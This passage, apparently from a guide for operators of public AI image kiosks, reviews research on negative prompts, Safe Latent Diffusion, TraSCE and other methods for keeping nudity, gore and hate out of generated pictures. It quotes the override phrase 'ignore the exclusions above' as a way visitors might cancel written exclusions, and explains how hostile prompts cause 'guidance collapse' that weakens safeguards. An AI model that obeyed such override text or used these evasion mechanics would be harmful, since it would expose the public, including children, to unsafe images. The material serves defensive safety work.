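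Guo and Du compared the methods on 200 deliberately difficult prompts, such as a bike without wheels, with two seeds each. Another AI model judged the pictures:

| Method | Unwanted item absent | Main subject present | Quality score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model, no negative prompt | 20% | 99% | 0.97 |
| Normalized Attention Guidance, original settings | 22% | 99% | 0.97 |
| Normalized Attention Guidance, stronger settings | 32% | 98% | 0.90 |
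| Value Sign Flip, settings for quality | 42% | 98% | 0.99 |
| Value Sign Flip, stronger settings | 55% | 87% | 0.95 |
| Ordinary guidance, 28 steps | 30% | 100% | 0.96 |

Value Sign Flip did better than ordinary guidance in a slower model, but even its stronger settings left the unwanted item in almost half the pictures. Removing wheels from a bike is harder than keeping clothes on someone who would normally wear them, so a negative prompt against nudity may work more often. The tests don't show whether it does, because their prompts covered ordinary objects, not nudity or gore. Value Sign Flip increased the time per picture from about 2.1 to 3 seconds, which would be acceptable at most kiosks.

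### Which current models accept one

Stable Diffusion models accept a negative prompt when they run with ordinary guidance. So does Qwen-Image, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba that Guo and Du also tested. Google Cloud's *Omit content using a negative prompt* describes an optional field for one in Google's Imagen and gives the example of "a pizza" with the negative prompt "pepperoni". Only some versions of Imagen support the field, so an operator needs to check the version.

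Other developers tell users to describe what they want to see. Black Forest Labs' *Does FLUX.2 support Negative Prompting?*, updated in June 2026, says that FLUX.2 does not support negative prompts and suggests replacing "no people" with "empty street, deserted scene". Google Cloud's *Gemini image generation best practices* similarly recommends "an empty, deserted street" over "no cars".

Some models have no separate field for negative prompts but can follow an exclusion in the main prompt. GPT-4o's image generator did this in Guo and Du's tests. Runware, a company that hosts image models, reports the same behavior for a Google model in its guide *Nano Banana 2*. Adding "Negative prompt: people, crowds, tourists" to the end of a request for the Trevi Fountain removed the crowd from the image. The model receives this text as part of the main prompt, despite the label, and doesn't subtract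 anything.

Whether a negative prompt works can differ between a model and its successor, or between versions of the same model. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) describes an open model with a 50-step version for further training and a 16-step version for speed, and operators should check each separately. The newest commercial models are fast enough to be attractive for a kiosk. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) advertises pictures in three seconds, and OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) advertises them in as little as six. But an operator should not assume that either model accepts a negative prompt.

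An operator can test whether a model ignores negative prompts by generating an image of a pizza twice with the same seed and settings, adding "pepperoni" as the negative prompt the second time. The test requires a model that normally produces exactly the same image when a request is repeated. If the two images are identical, the negative prompt did nothing. If they differ, it had some effect, but the operator still has to find out how well it removes the content that matters. If a service doesn't let users fix the seed, comparing 20 pizza images made with the negative prompt to 20 made without it gives a rougher answer.

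### Why "no nudity" in the main prompt is less dependable

Guidance pushes the picture towards the main prompt and away from the negative one, so writing "no nudity" in the main prompt can have the opposite effect to putting "nudity" in the negative prompt. If the network responds to "nudity" but not to "no", the instruction pushes the picture towards nudity. In the earlier example, suppose that adding "no nudity" to "a woman on a beach" raised the prompt's value from 0.3 to 0.5. With an empty negative prompt and a scale of 8, the result would rise from 1.7 to 3.3.

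Text encoders often fail to capture the meaning of "no" in a prompt. Guo and Du measured how similarly a version of CLIP, the family of text encoders used in early Stable Diffusion models, encodes different phrases. On a scale where 1 means identical, "a dog running" and "a dog not running" scored 0.92, while "a dog" and "a dog running" scored 0.87. Adding "not" therefore changed the encoder's output less than adding "running" did, even though "not" reversed the meaning.

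The same problem appears in generated images, which can include things the prompt said to leave out. Koulischer and colleagues say that Stable Diffusion is almost certain to produce a moustache when asked for a nineteenth-century gentleman "without a mustache". Guo and Du report that asking for a scientist who is not wearing glasses can produce glasses more often than just asking for a scientist. Google Cloud warns Imagen users that the model may read "no people" as a request for people. A better text encoder would help, but Guo and Du point out that the image network may still add something it strongly associates with the rest of the scene.

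Guo and Du used Qwen-Image to test their 200 difficult prompts, putting the exclusion either in a negative prompt or in the main prompt. The unwanted item was absent from only 19% of the pictures with the negative prompt and only 10% with the exclusion in the main prompt.

Models built around a large language model handle such instructions much better. With the exclusion in the main prompt, GPT-4o left out the unwanted item in 71% of the pictures, more than any negative-prompt method in the comparison. Nano Banana, an earlier Google model, left it out in 50%. Both date from 2025, and their successors may well do better. A written exclusion is worth including on a current model of this kind, but GPT-4o's 29% failure rate on hard cases is too high for an operator to rely on the exclusion alone.

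A written exclusion is also in the same prompt as the visitor's text, so someone could add "ignore the exclusions above", which might cancel them. Visitors can't change a separate negative prompt, though an explicit request can still overpower it.

If a model doesn't accept negative prompts, the operator can follow the developers' advice and describe the desired picture, for example by adding "wearing a thick winter coat" to every request for a person. This avoids the problem with "no", but it doesn't always work. One of de Groote and Riccio's artists found that "fully clothed" failed to put clothes on a man. Gore and hateful imagery also have no visible opposite to describe, as nudity does in clothing.

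## What practitioners write in a negative prompt

Where a model accepts a negative prompt, users usually write it as comma-separated nouns and adjectives, such as "blurry, watermark, extra fingers", a convention they picked up mostly by copying lists that seemed to work for someone else. They leave out "no" and "without" because the subtraction already negates the terms. Writing "no nudity" in a negative prompt will steer the picture away from clothed people if the encoder processes the negation, and will work the same as "nudity" if it ignores the "no".

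Oppenlaender and colleagues give three common reasons for using a negative prompt: to reduce glitches, exclude certain subjects and avoid poor quality. Only the second is about safety, and the lists people share are mostly about the other two.

### Where the stock lists come from

In *Civiverse*, De Rosa Palmini, Wagner and Cetinic (2024) collected data on 6.5 million images that users had posted on CivitAI, a site for sharing open image models, between October 2023 and April 2024. They split 5.7 million different negative prompts at the commas and counted the terms. "Bad anatomy" was the most frequent, at about 2% of the total, followed by "watermark", "worst quality", "blurry" and "low quality". None of the 15 most frequent terms concerned nudity, gore or hate.

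The researchers grouped about 11,000 of the more common terms by meaning. Nudity came up, but often in terms for the size, colour or malformation of breasts and genitals. Some of these users were probably trying to fix drawing errors in nude images, not to avoid nudity. That would fit the site, where the share of images rated above PG-13 rose from 55% to 73% in those seven months. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues caution that strict rules elsewhere may drive people who want explicit images to CivitAI, so its users may not be typical. Still, an operator who copies a popular list may be copying the priorities of people who made pictures for themselves and had no reason to keep them suitable for children.

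Some users share ready-made "safe for work" negative prompts. A file of presets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, contains two versions of the same stock list. The plain version has 40 terms, nearly all about badly drawn bodies. The "sfw" version adds six more at the front: "NSFW", "Cleavage", "Pubic Hair", "Nudity", "Naked" and "Au naturel". Its safe-for-work terms cover only nudity, with none for blood, weapons or hateful symbols.

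Both versions also contain the word "censored". In a negative prompt, this steers the picture away from black bars and pixelation, which suits someone who wants uncensored nudity. Whoever made the safe version evidently left it in. Another preset in the file lists "covered navel", which would tend to expose the midriff. An operator should therefore read a copied list term by term and consider what avoiding each one would produce.

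Copied lists also pick up other leftover terms. In 2024-style web demos on Hugging Face, the operator's negative prompt often appears in an editable box with default text. In *add to negative prompt*, linoyts, a Hugging Face staff member, proposed adding ten terms to one such default, including "nudity", "lingerie", "swimsuit" and "see-through". The list still included "deformed cat", "pet collar", "blue" and "green", apparently left over from earlier pictures. On a general-purpose screen, the two colours would work against any visitor who wanted a blue sea or a green field.

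The habit has carried over to newer models. WaveSpeed's *Z-Image Negative Prompt Resource Package* offers more than 50 templates to copy for the Z-Image model, but its writer advises against using them all at once. After a failure, the writer adds only the term that matches it, then tests again.

### Negative embeddings

A negative embedding replaces a long list with a single made-up word. To create one, a user can generate a set of bad pictures by entering a stock list such as "ugly, blurry, bad anatomy" as the main prompt. The user then trains a new token to represent what those pictures have in common and puts it in the negative prompt. Researchers have also trained negative embeddings directly, by adjusting them until a second model scored the resulting pictures higher.

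Embeddings are convenient, but a poor choice as the main safeguard on a public screen. An embedding is a file of numbers, so an operator can't read it to check whether it covers nudity, as they could with a list of words. Most are made to improve picture quality and may have no effect on nudity. They also depend on the text encoder they were trained for. If the software hasn't loaded the file, it treats the embedding's name as ordinary text, usually without warning.

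One negative prompt in a file on Hugging Face combines all these habits. It begins with "(nsfw:1.5)", where 1.5 is a weight, and then calls two embeddings, "verybadimagenegative_v1.3" and "ng_deepnegative_v1_75t". Stock terms follow, which the user seems to have pasted from several places, since "lowres", "bad anatomy" and "cropped" each appear twice. The term "worst quality" has a weight of 2, higher than that of "nsfw".

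### Brackets and numbers

Users add brackets or numbers to give a term more weight. *プロンプトの強調構文には違いがある* ("There are differences in prompt emphasis syntax"), a Japanese guide, compares the rules of two popular tools. In the most common web interface for Stable Diffusion, by the developer Automatic1111, each pair of round brackets multiplies a term's weight by 1.1. In NovelAI, a commercial service, each pair of curly brackets multiplies it by 1.05. Invoke, another interface, uses plus and minus signs, or a number after a bracketed term.

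| Tool | What the user types | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Common web interface | (nudity) | 1.1 |
| Common web interface | ((nudity)) | 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 |
| Common web interface | (((nudity))) | 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.331 |
| Common web interface | (nudity:1.5) | 1.5 |
| Common web interface | [nudity] | 1 ÷ 1.1 = 0.91 |
| NovelAI | {{nudity}} | 1.05 × 1.05 = 1.1025 |
| Invoke | (nudity)1.5 | 1.5 |

The web interface multiplies the text encoder's output for a weighted word by its weight, then rescales the output for the whole prompt to keep the average the same. A weight of 1.5 therefore doesn't make nudity 1.5 times less likely, and nobody can predict its effect without trying it. Emphasising every term achieves little, because the rescaling largely cancels out the weights.

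Emphasis is a feature of these tools. *Why Do AI Prompts Use Brackets?* points out that neither CLIP nor the original Stable Diffusion has it. Software without the feature passes the brackets to the encoder as punctuation. The pasted list on Hugging Face contains "{Multiple people}" among its round brackets, which looks like NovelAI syntax that would do nothing in the web interface. *Advanced Prompt Syntax*, part of the documentation for the SwarmUI interface, notes that emphasis weights work well on models that use CLIP but not on newer models with other text encoders.

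### The limit of 77 tokens

The CLIP encoder in early Stable Diffusion models accepts 77 tokens. Two of them mark the start and end of the text, which leaves 75 for the prompt. Every comma takes one, and an unusual word can take two or three. What happens to a longer list depends on the software:

- The original Stable Diffusion code drops everything after the 75th token without telling the user.
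- The common web interface splits the list into chunks of 75 tokens, encodes each chunk separately and gives the image network all of them.
- Some programs stop with an error, as a developer reported in *Token indices sequence length is longer than the specified maximum sequence length* after trying a text of 84 tokens.

This is why the preset file on Hugging Face also has a "Low Token" version, cut down to 17 terms. Its maker kept terms about quality, anatomy and stray lettering, but none about safety. Embeddings don't always save space. The "75t" in "ng_deepnegative_v1_75t" apparently stands for 75 tokens, enough to fill the encoder by itself.

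An operator who doesn't know how the software handles long lists should put the safety terms first. The pizza test also works here. If deleting the last ten terms doesn't change the picture generated from the same seed, the software is probably ignoring the end of the list.

### The list behind Artworks Reimagined

The model that Oppenlaender and colleagues built for their installation is public on Replicate, a service that runs models online. Its page, joetm's *camerabooth-openpose-style*, shows the default negative prompt in full. One version of the model has extra settings for the public or private booth and for the code word each participant received, so it is probably the closest to what ran at the event. Its negative prompt has 69 terms, two of which ("disfigured" and "mutated") are repeats. Sorted by purpose, they look like this:

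| Purpose | Terms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Badly drawn bodies and faces | 36 | extra fingers, bad anatomy, long neck |
| Image quality | 14 | blurry, lowres, duplicated |
| Lettering, logos and frames | 9 | text, watermark, canvas frame |
| Colour and medium | 6 | grayscale, sketches, 3d |
| Gore, at least loosely | 3 | mutilated, amputated limbs, morbid |
| Nudity | 1 | nsfw |
| Hate | 0 | none |

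A few terms could go in more than one row, but moving them would hardly change the proportions. About 94% of the list is not directly related to safety, although the researchers intended the negative prompt to prevent unsafe pictures as well as bad ones. The list closely resembles what people write on CivitAI and includes 12 of the 15 most frequent terms in Civiverse.

The only direct term for nudity, "nsfw", is not a very good one. Web captions are more likely to describe a picture as "nude" or "naked", so a model trained on them probably associates those words with nudity more strongly. The "nsfw" label makes more sense for models trained on tagged images. Pony Diffusion, for example, has its own tags for safe, questionable and explicit pictures, according to the preset file on Hugging Face. Its users can put the explicit tag in the negative prompt.

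Two of the other terms may not do what the researchers wanted. "No arms" breaks the usual rule against using "no" in a negative prompt. It is meant to prevent figures without arms, but if the encoder ignores "no", the term would steer the picture away from arms. "By Bad Artist" may come from a negative embedding with a similar name, but without the embedding file it is three ordinary words.

Nine terms concern lettering and frames. Practitioners probably included them because early Stable Diffusion models filled pictures with garbled letters, but they might also help with safety. If "text" and "words" keep writing out of the picture, they also keep out slogans and slurs.

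"Nsfw" is in triple brackets, as are "text", "words", "blurry" and one of the two mentions of "disfigured". If the installation's software interpreted brackets as the common web interface does, all five terms had a weight of 1.331, so "nsfw" had the same weight as "blurry". If it did not, the brackets gave "nsfw" no extra weight and only used up tokens.

The list is also far too long for the encoder, at more than 180 tokens if each word and comma counts as one. Software that splits long text would need at least three chunks. Software that cuts it off would keep at most the first 30 terms, and fewer in practice, because words like "disfigured" can take more than one token. "Nsfw" is first and "mutilated" eleventh, so both would be kept, but "amputated limbs", "morbid" and more than half of the anatomy terms would be lost. It is unclear from the model's page how its software, which builds on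 the T2I-Adapter system, handles brackets or long text. Because the list might be cut off, putting "nsfw" first was sensible, though that may not have been the reason for it.

The exact version of the model also matters. joetm has published 25 versions, which the page lists without dates. In at least one of them, joetm's default negative prompt is similar but lacks "nsfw", so it has no term for nudity. Someone who reused that version would have copied a well-known installation's safeguard without its most important term. Replicate also applies a default only when the operator leaves the field empty, so anyone who sends their own negative prompt replaces the whole list, including "nsfw". An operator should record which version and which text the installation uses, and check both again after any update.

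### A list written for safety

Schramowski and colleagues wrote a very different list. They needed a description of inappropriate content for Safe Latent Diffusion, and based it on the content policies of services such as DALL-E. They also tried the description as an ordinary negative prompt. It has 20 terms, which fall into five groups:

- **Hate and cruelty:** hate, harassment, humiliation, cruelty
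- **Violence and injury:** violence, brutality, harm, suffering, suicide, blood, weapons
- **Sexual and obscene content:** nudity, sexual, bodily fluids, obscene gestures
- **Abuse of children:** child abuse
- **Crime:** illegal activity, drug use, theft, vandalism

This negative prompt shares no terms with the list for Artworks Reimagined. It explicitly lists nudity, violence and hate, and its roughly 25 words fit easily within the 75-token limit, so it is the better starting point for a public screen.

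The weakness of this negative prompt is that it is worded like a policy. It lists things a camera can see, such as "blood", "weapons" and "nudity", alongside judgements about a scene, such as "hate", "harm" and "illegal activity", which people seldom put in captions. A negative prompt can only steer away from whatever the model associates with a word, and for these judgements the associations may be vague or wrong. For instance, if a model links "hate" to angry faces, the negative prompt might not prevent a cheerful racist caricature.

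Some of the broader terms could also suppress acceptable images. "Suffering" and "blood" work against many religious paintings, and "weapons" against pictures of knights in armour. Schramowski and colleagues expected users to adapt the list, and noted that terms are easy to add or remove. For a children's screen, an operator probably doesn't need "theft", but might well want terms for underwear and open wounds, which the list leaves out.

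### Beauty, disability and "bad anatomy"

Dinkar and colleagues object to stock lists for another reason. They argue that terms such as "ugly", "disfigured" and "bad proportions" impose a narrow ideal of beauty on every picture, and ask who gets to decide which proportions are bad. They found such terms in the list that Freepik, one of F-Lite's makers, suggests for the model, and harsher ones, including "dehydrated" and "gross proportions", in the instructions for a popular model for realistic photos. In their view, developers are actively recommending this bias, so it is more than an accident of the training data.

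Civiverse shows that users also list "overweight", "anorexic" and "fat woman" in their negative prompts, along with acne, pimples and age spots. Some exclude "maternity" clothes and clothes that look "poor".

The objection is stronger in a public hall. The list for Artworks Reimagined steers pictures away from missing arms, missing legs, missing fingers, amputated limbs, crossed eyes and "bad skin", and some visitors have these features. A visitor with one arm who poses for the camera might get back a figure with two, in front of a crowd, because the operator's text steered the model away from bodies like theirs. Oppenlaender and colleagues don't report a case like this, and the skeleton from the camera may affect the figure more than the text does. Even so, an operator would find the wording hard to defend if someone asked to see it.

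These lists also have some merit. Dinkar and colleagues accept that some terms serve only to prevent errors such as bodies with four legs. Such errors were common in early Stable Diffusion models and can upset people. A figure with a detached arm can look like the victim of an accident, so "disconnected limbs" may help keep out gory images. Dinkar and colleagues also did not test their argument. They used no negative prompts in their own experiment, following a guide that advised against them for Stable Diffusion 3.5, so it is unknown how much a term like "cross-eyed" changes the people in the pictures.

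Operators can keep most of the benefit by choosing terms for drawing errors, such as "extra legs" and "disconnected limbs", and dropping terms that describe or judge how a person might look, such as "missing arms", "cross-eyed", "bad skin", "fat" and "ugly". Newer models draw hands and limbs much better, so operators using them may not need anatomy terms at all.

### A short list that puts safety first

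The following 14 terms would suit a general-purpose screen with children present. They name visible things, starting with nudity, and need only about 30 tokens, so even software that cuts off long text should keep them all. They have no brackets because an operator can add these later for emphasis, if tests show that the software supports them and a particular term needs them. Nobody has measured how well this exact combination works, and an operator should adapt it to the installation's subject.

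| Term | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| nudity, naked | Plain words for the most likely accident, and common in captions |
| topless | Names the partial nudity that detectors of exposed genitals miss |
| lingerie, bikini | Cover sexualised pictures of people who are technically dressed; a seaside installation might drop "bikini" |
| nsfw | Helps mainly with models trained on tagged images, and costs little on others |
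| blood, gore | Name what a viewer would see, where "violence" leaves it open |
| open wound | Covers injuries with little blood |
| corpse | Covers death without any visible injury |
| gun | More specific than "weapons", so it leaves swords in historical scenes alone |
| swastika | A hateful symbol with a definite shape; it also works against Hindu and Buddhist uses of the sign, and does nothing about caricatures |
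| text | May keep out slogans and slurs, as well as garbled letters |
| disconnected limbs | Prevents a drawing error that can look like gore, without describing any visitor |

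## How much a negative prompt suppresses, and stronger versions of it

On the I2P benchmark, a negative prompt written for safety removes more than half of the inappropriate images. Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023) measured this on 11 open models in *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation*. For every I2P prompt, they generated ten images on each model without a safeguard, ten with a negative prompt and ten with a related method called Semantic Guidance (SEGA), over 1.5 million images in total. Their negative prompt was "an image showing" followed by Schramowski and colleagues' list of 20 terms. The Q16 and NudeNet detectors classified the images.

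With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the negative prompt cut the share of inappropriate images from 38% to 16% overall and from 29% to 8% on I2P's sexual prompts. Q16's false positives probably account for some of the remaining images flagged as inappropriate. SEGA, which adds separate guidance away from the unwanted content and is designed to change little else in the picture, cut the shares to 11% overall and 5% on the sexual prompts.

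Filtering the training data reduced inappropriate images much less than the negative prompt did. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, still produced inappropriate images 23% of the time for sexual prompts and 36% of the time overall. Adding the negative prompt lowered these rates to 6% and 14%. The negative prompt is therefore the better choice for an operator who can use only one of the two methods, but they can be combined.

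### The worst prompt in 25

Brack and colleagues also report an "expected maximum", which matters more to an operator than the average. They repeatedly drew 25 prompts, took the highest share of inappropriate images that any one prompt produced, and averaged that figure over all the draws. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the negative prompt cut the average share of inappropriate images by more than half, but lowered the expected maximum only from 97% without a safeguard to 80%.

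If the remaining failures were spread evenly over all the prompts, the worst of 25 would reach only about 40%, through bad luck with the seeds. The actual figure is twice that, so the negative prompt must work well on most prompts and hardly at all on a few. A visitor who happens on one of those few will probably get a bad picture at the first attempt and another at the second. A low average is little comfort then, because one picture is enough to cause a complaint. (An ordinary set of 25 museum requests would do better.)

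| Model | Average, no safeguard | Average, negative prompt | Worst of 25, no safeguard | Worst of 25, negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 38% | 16% | 97% | 80% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 36% | 14% | 98% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 35% | 13% | 97% | 74% |
| MultiFusion | 31% | 6% | 92% | 47% |
| Cutesexyrobutts | 51% | 29% | 100% | 94% |
| Paella | 55% | 40% | 100% | 97% |

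MultiFusion has the same image network as Stable Diffusion 1.4 but a text encoder built on a more powerful language model. Brack and colleagues attribute MultiFusion's low scores to this encoder, because a negative prompt can only work if the encoder captures its meaning. Cutesexyrobutts, a version of Stable Diffusion tuned for sexualised images, isn't fit for a public screen even with a negative prompt. Paella's poor results surprised the researchers because its training data came from the same web collection as that of the other models.

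A smaller study also found that negative prompts fail on some prompts. Peng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generation via Inference-Time Prompt-Noise Optimization*, generated ten images for each of the 331 hardest I2P prompts and kept only the safest image for each prompt. Q16 still flagged 17% of the kept images made with a negative prompt, compared with 43% of those made without one. So for about 56 prompts, presumably none of the ten images made with a negative prompt passed. A panel of four vision-language models, which interpret both pictures and text, flagged only 9%.

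### What a different detector finds

The measured benefit of a negative prompt depends heavily on the detector. In *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*, Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025) tested the same 20-term negative prompt on 300 I2P prompts, 50 from each category except hate. The negative prompt lowered the share of inappropriate images, as measured with Q16 and NudeNet, from 49% to 27% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 45% to 24% on version 2.0 and from 43% to 22% on version 2.1.

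They then judged the version 1.4 images with the Multi-Headed Safety Classifier (MHSC) as an alternative to Q16:

| I2P category | Q16 and NudeNet: no safeguard | Q16 and NudeNet: negative prompt | MHSC: no safeguard | MHSC: negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 63% | 39% | 48% | 26% |
| Violence | 43% | 23% | 27% | 24% |
| Shocking | 60% | 36% | 26% | 18% |
| All six categories | 49% | 27% | 25% | 17% |

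Both detectors flagged clearly fewer sexual images with the negative prompt. For violence, the number flagged by Q16 and NudeNet together fell by nearly half, while the number flagged by MHSC barely changed. The negative prompt may have made the pictures look less grim, so Q16 flagged fewer of them, without removing the violence. With only 50 prompts per category, the difference could also be partly chance. Either way, an operator shouldn't rely on a negative prompt to keep out gore.

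Jeon and colleagues used the negative prompt mainly as a baseline for their method, in which a vision-language model checks each picture and rewrites the request if the picture is unsafe. Up to three rewrites on top of the negative prompt lowered the overall rate of unsafe pictures from 27% to 10% on the Q16 and NudeNet measure. Each rewrite requires another picture, so a visitor could wait up to four times as long.

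### Guidance collapse

A negative prompt loses its effect when the request closely resembles it, because the model's predictions for the two prompts are then almost the same. Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024) call this "guidance collapse" in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*.

In the earlier one-number example, "nudity" gave 0.9, the empty prompt gave 0.1 and the guidance scale was 8. Suppose a visitor's request gives 0.88:

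0.9 + 8 × (0.88 − 0.9) = 0.74

The push away from nudity is only 0.16, and it starts from 0.9, so the result still points firmly towards nudity. Jain and colleagues keep the push but start from the empty prompt's prediction, which they call unconditional anchoring:

0.1 + 8 × (0.88 − 0.9) = −0.06

The two rules always differ by the gap between the negative prompt and the empty prompt, which is 0.8 here. This makes little difference when the push is strong, but it decides the outcome when the push is weak:

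| Request | Prompt value | Ordinary negative prompt | Anchored on the empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A woman on a beach" | 0.3 | −3.9 | −4.7 |
| Close to the negative prompt | 0.88 | 0.74 | −0.06 |
| Same as the negative prompt | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| More explicit than the negative prompt | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

The last row shows that anchoring helps but cannot stop every request.

A request can cause guidance collapse without containing any of the words in the negative prompt, because collapse depends only on the model's predictions. Jain and colleagues checked this by measuring the distance between the two predictions at each step. The distance fell below 1 in 39% of cases for prompts that other researchers designed to defeat safeguards, compared with 10% for ordinary prompts.

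### TraSCE

Their full method, TraSCE (Trajectory Steering for Concept Suppression), also adjusts the canvas at each step to bring the two predictions closer together. Once they match, the anchored rule leaves only the empty prompt's prediction, so the visitor's request loses its influence on that step. The adjustment is strong only when the predictions are already close, and almost vanishes when they are far apart, as they usually are for harmless requests.

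Jain and colleagues tested negative prompting and TraSCE, a stronger version of it, on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the negative prompt "naked, nude, bare, exposed, stripped, topless, male genitalia, buttocks". Across roughly 1,580 deliberately hostile prompts, NudeNet detected nudity in 92% of cases without a safeguard, 36% with an ordinary negative prompt and 11% with TraSCE.

On I2P, whose prompts were not written to defeat a safeguard, the ordinary negative prompt cut nudity from 17.8% to 0.7%, and TraSCE lowered it only slightly further, to 0.5%. TraSCE is therefore most useful where visitors can type freely and some will try to get around the safeguards. Where visitors choose from menus or strike poses instead, it would add little protection against nudity.

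The 0.7% is also far below the 8% that Brack and colleagues found on sexual prompts with the 20-term list. Concrete words for body parts and undress may well work better than a broad list of harmful content. But Jain and colleagues counted only what NudeNet detected, while Brack and colleagues also counted everything Q16 flagged, so the comparison doesn't establish that concrete words work better.

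Violence was much harder to suppress. On 750 hostile prompts, with "violence, blood" as the negative prompt, the Q16 detector flagged 95% of the images made with ordinary negative prompting and 50% of those made with TraSCE. The researchers call these figures only indicative because violence is loosely defined and the detector is noisy.

On an A100, a data-centre graphics card, TraSCE took 14.3 seconds to make a picture, compared with 5.5 seconds for an ordinary negative prompt. Most of the extra time went on the canvas adjustment, and anchoring alone took 6.8 seconds. On a subset of 285 hostile prompts, anchoring alone lowered the success rate from 27% to 9%, while the full method lowered it to 2%. An operator who can edit the sampling code can therefore get most of the benefit from anchoring, which changes one term in the formula.

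Image quality suffered little on everyday captions. Jain and colleagues measured it with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs, so a lower score is better. The score was 16.7 without a safeguard, 18.3 with a negative prompt and 17.4 with TraSCE. However, suppressing one kind of object can damage pictures of others, at least at the settings used in a test with ten kinds. When the researchers used TraSCE to suppress one kind, a classifier's accuracy on the other nine fell from 78% to 56%.

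The researchers also applied TraSCE to FLUX.1 [dev]. The number of I2P images that NudeNet flagged as explicit fell from 605 to 10, but the time per picture rose from 30 to 48 seconds on a faster card.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), by Schramowski and colleagues, is an older method that also starts from the empty prompt. It aims to correct only the parts of a prediction that lead towards unsafe content:

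1. **Third prediction.** At each step, the network makes one prediction with the empty prompt, one with the visitor's prompt and one with a safety text, which is the 20-term list.
2. **Threshold.** The software compares the visitor's prediction with the safety prediction, number by number. If the visitor's number exceeds the safety number by more than a small threshold, the software leaves it alone. Otherwise it applies a correction.
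3. **Correction.** The correction is the difference between the safety prediction and the empty prediction, multiplied by a factor. The factor grows with the distance between the visitor's number and the safety number, up to a cap of 1.
4. **Warm-up.** The software makes no corrections during the first few steps, so that the layout of the picture can form.
5. **Momentum.** The software keeps a running average of the corrections, including those it calculated but did not apply during the warm-up, and adds part of it to each new one. Corrections that keep pointing the same way therefore grow stronger.

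The resulting formula is:

guided prediction = empty-prompt prediction + *s* × (prompt prediction − empty-prompt prediction − correction)

For "a woman on a beach", the correction reaches its cap and equals 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Without momentum, the result is 0.1 + 8 × (0.3 − 0.1 − 0.8) = −4.7, the same as when anchoring on the empty prompt.

The threshold can switch the correction off when a request is very explicit. If the request gives 1.0, it exceeds the safety text's 0.9 by 0.1, which is more than the usual threshold of 0.025 or less. The correction then switches off, and the result is 7.3, the same as with no safeguard. Real predictions contain thousands of numbers, so the correction is unlikely to switch off for all of them at once, but an ordinary negative prompt doesn't have this weakness.

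Schramowski and colleagues offer four settings, which differ in warm-up, threshold and strength. These are the shares of inappropriate images on I2P with Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Safeguard | Warm-up steps | Sexual | Violence | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35% | 43% | 39% |
| Ordinary negative prompt | – | 12% | 24% | 18% |
| SLD, weak | 15 | 23% | 36% | 29% |
| SLD, medium | 10 | 14% | 23% | 19% |
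| SLD, strong | 7 | 9% | 17% | 13% |
| SLD, maximum | 0 | 6% | 14% | 9% |

The medium setting does about as well as a negative prompt, and only the two strongest settings do better. The maximum setting's 9% is roughly Q16's false positive rate, so few of those images may actually be inappropriate. But the expected maximum over 25 prompts was still 60%, compared with 96% without a safeguard.

The settings also differ in what they remove, which the percentages don't show. The weak setting removes superficial blood splatter but not severe injuries, and may leave nudity in pictures that look like oil paintings. The medium setting turns a nude into a figure in a bikini, and the stronger ones add more clothing, such as a dress. Only the strongest settings make sense for a children's screen, and Schramowski and colleagues also recommend checking the finished image.

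They also repeated their "[country] body" experiment with the strong setting. Nudity fell from 35% to 9% across the 50 countries, and from over 75% to 12% for Japan. The countries whose prompts had produced the most nudity still tended to produce more than the others, so the method weakened the association between nationality and nudity without removing it.

SLD changes pictures less than a negative prompt does at its milder settings, and it leaves the negative prompt free for other uses. Jain and colleagues found that SLD took 6.8 seconds per picture, about a quarter longer than with a negative prompt.

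Studies disagree on how SLD affects image quality. Participants in Schramowski and colleagues' user study rated the SLD picture at least as good as the original about 63% of the time, even at the maximum setting. Jain and colleagues found that the maximum setting raised FID from 16.7 to 28.8, a far larger loss of quality than a negative prompt caused. An operator should look at a few hundred ordinary pictures before choosing that setting.

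### Negative prompts written during generation

Chang, Kim and Choi (2025), in *Dynamic VLM-Guided Negative Prompting for Diffusion Models*, have a vision-language model write the negative prompt while the picture is forming:

1. Stable Diffusion starts removing noise as usual.
2. At ten of the 50 steps, most of them early, the software estimates what the finished picture will look like.
3. The vision-language model looks at this blurry preview and names anything inappropriate, such as "Buttocks".
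4. The software uses those words as the negative prompt until the next check, when the model may drop them or add others.

At the same strength, a changing negative prompt suppresses less than a fixed one. Across three sets of hostile prompts, 388 in total, nudity appeared in 86% of cases without a safeguard. At a strength of 15, it appeared in 4% of cases with the fixed prompt and 14% with the changing one.

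The changing prompt leaves harmless pictures almost unchanged. Chang and colleagues measured how well pictures matched 100 everyday captions, using the CLIP score, where higher is better. When they raised the strength to 20, the fixed prompt's score dropped from 0.313 to 0.277, while the changing prompt's stayed at 0.311. At that strength, the changing prompt let nudity through in 8% of the hostile cases. A fixed prompt weak enough to match captions equally well let it through in 24%. The changing prompt is therefore the better compromise if picture quality matters, but a strong fixed prompt is better for an operator who cares only about suppression.

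Speed is the main obstacle. Generating a picture took 30 seconds, compared with 12 for their version of a fixed negative prompt and 8 without one. That is a long wait at a kiosk with a queue and far too slow for live video. The method also depends on the vision-language model recognising objectionable content in an unfinished image, which is probably easier for a bare chest than for an insulting caricature.

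### Erasing a concept from the weights

Developers can also change the image network so that it no longer produces a concept. Some methods retrain the network, for example to make pictures of nudity less likely. Others directly calculate new values for some of its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Developers make either change once, before the installation opens, and it requires no extra prediction for each picture. Visitors cannot switch it off, and unlike a negative prompt, it does not depend on a text box that a software update could clear.

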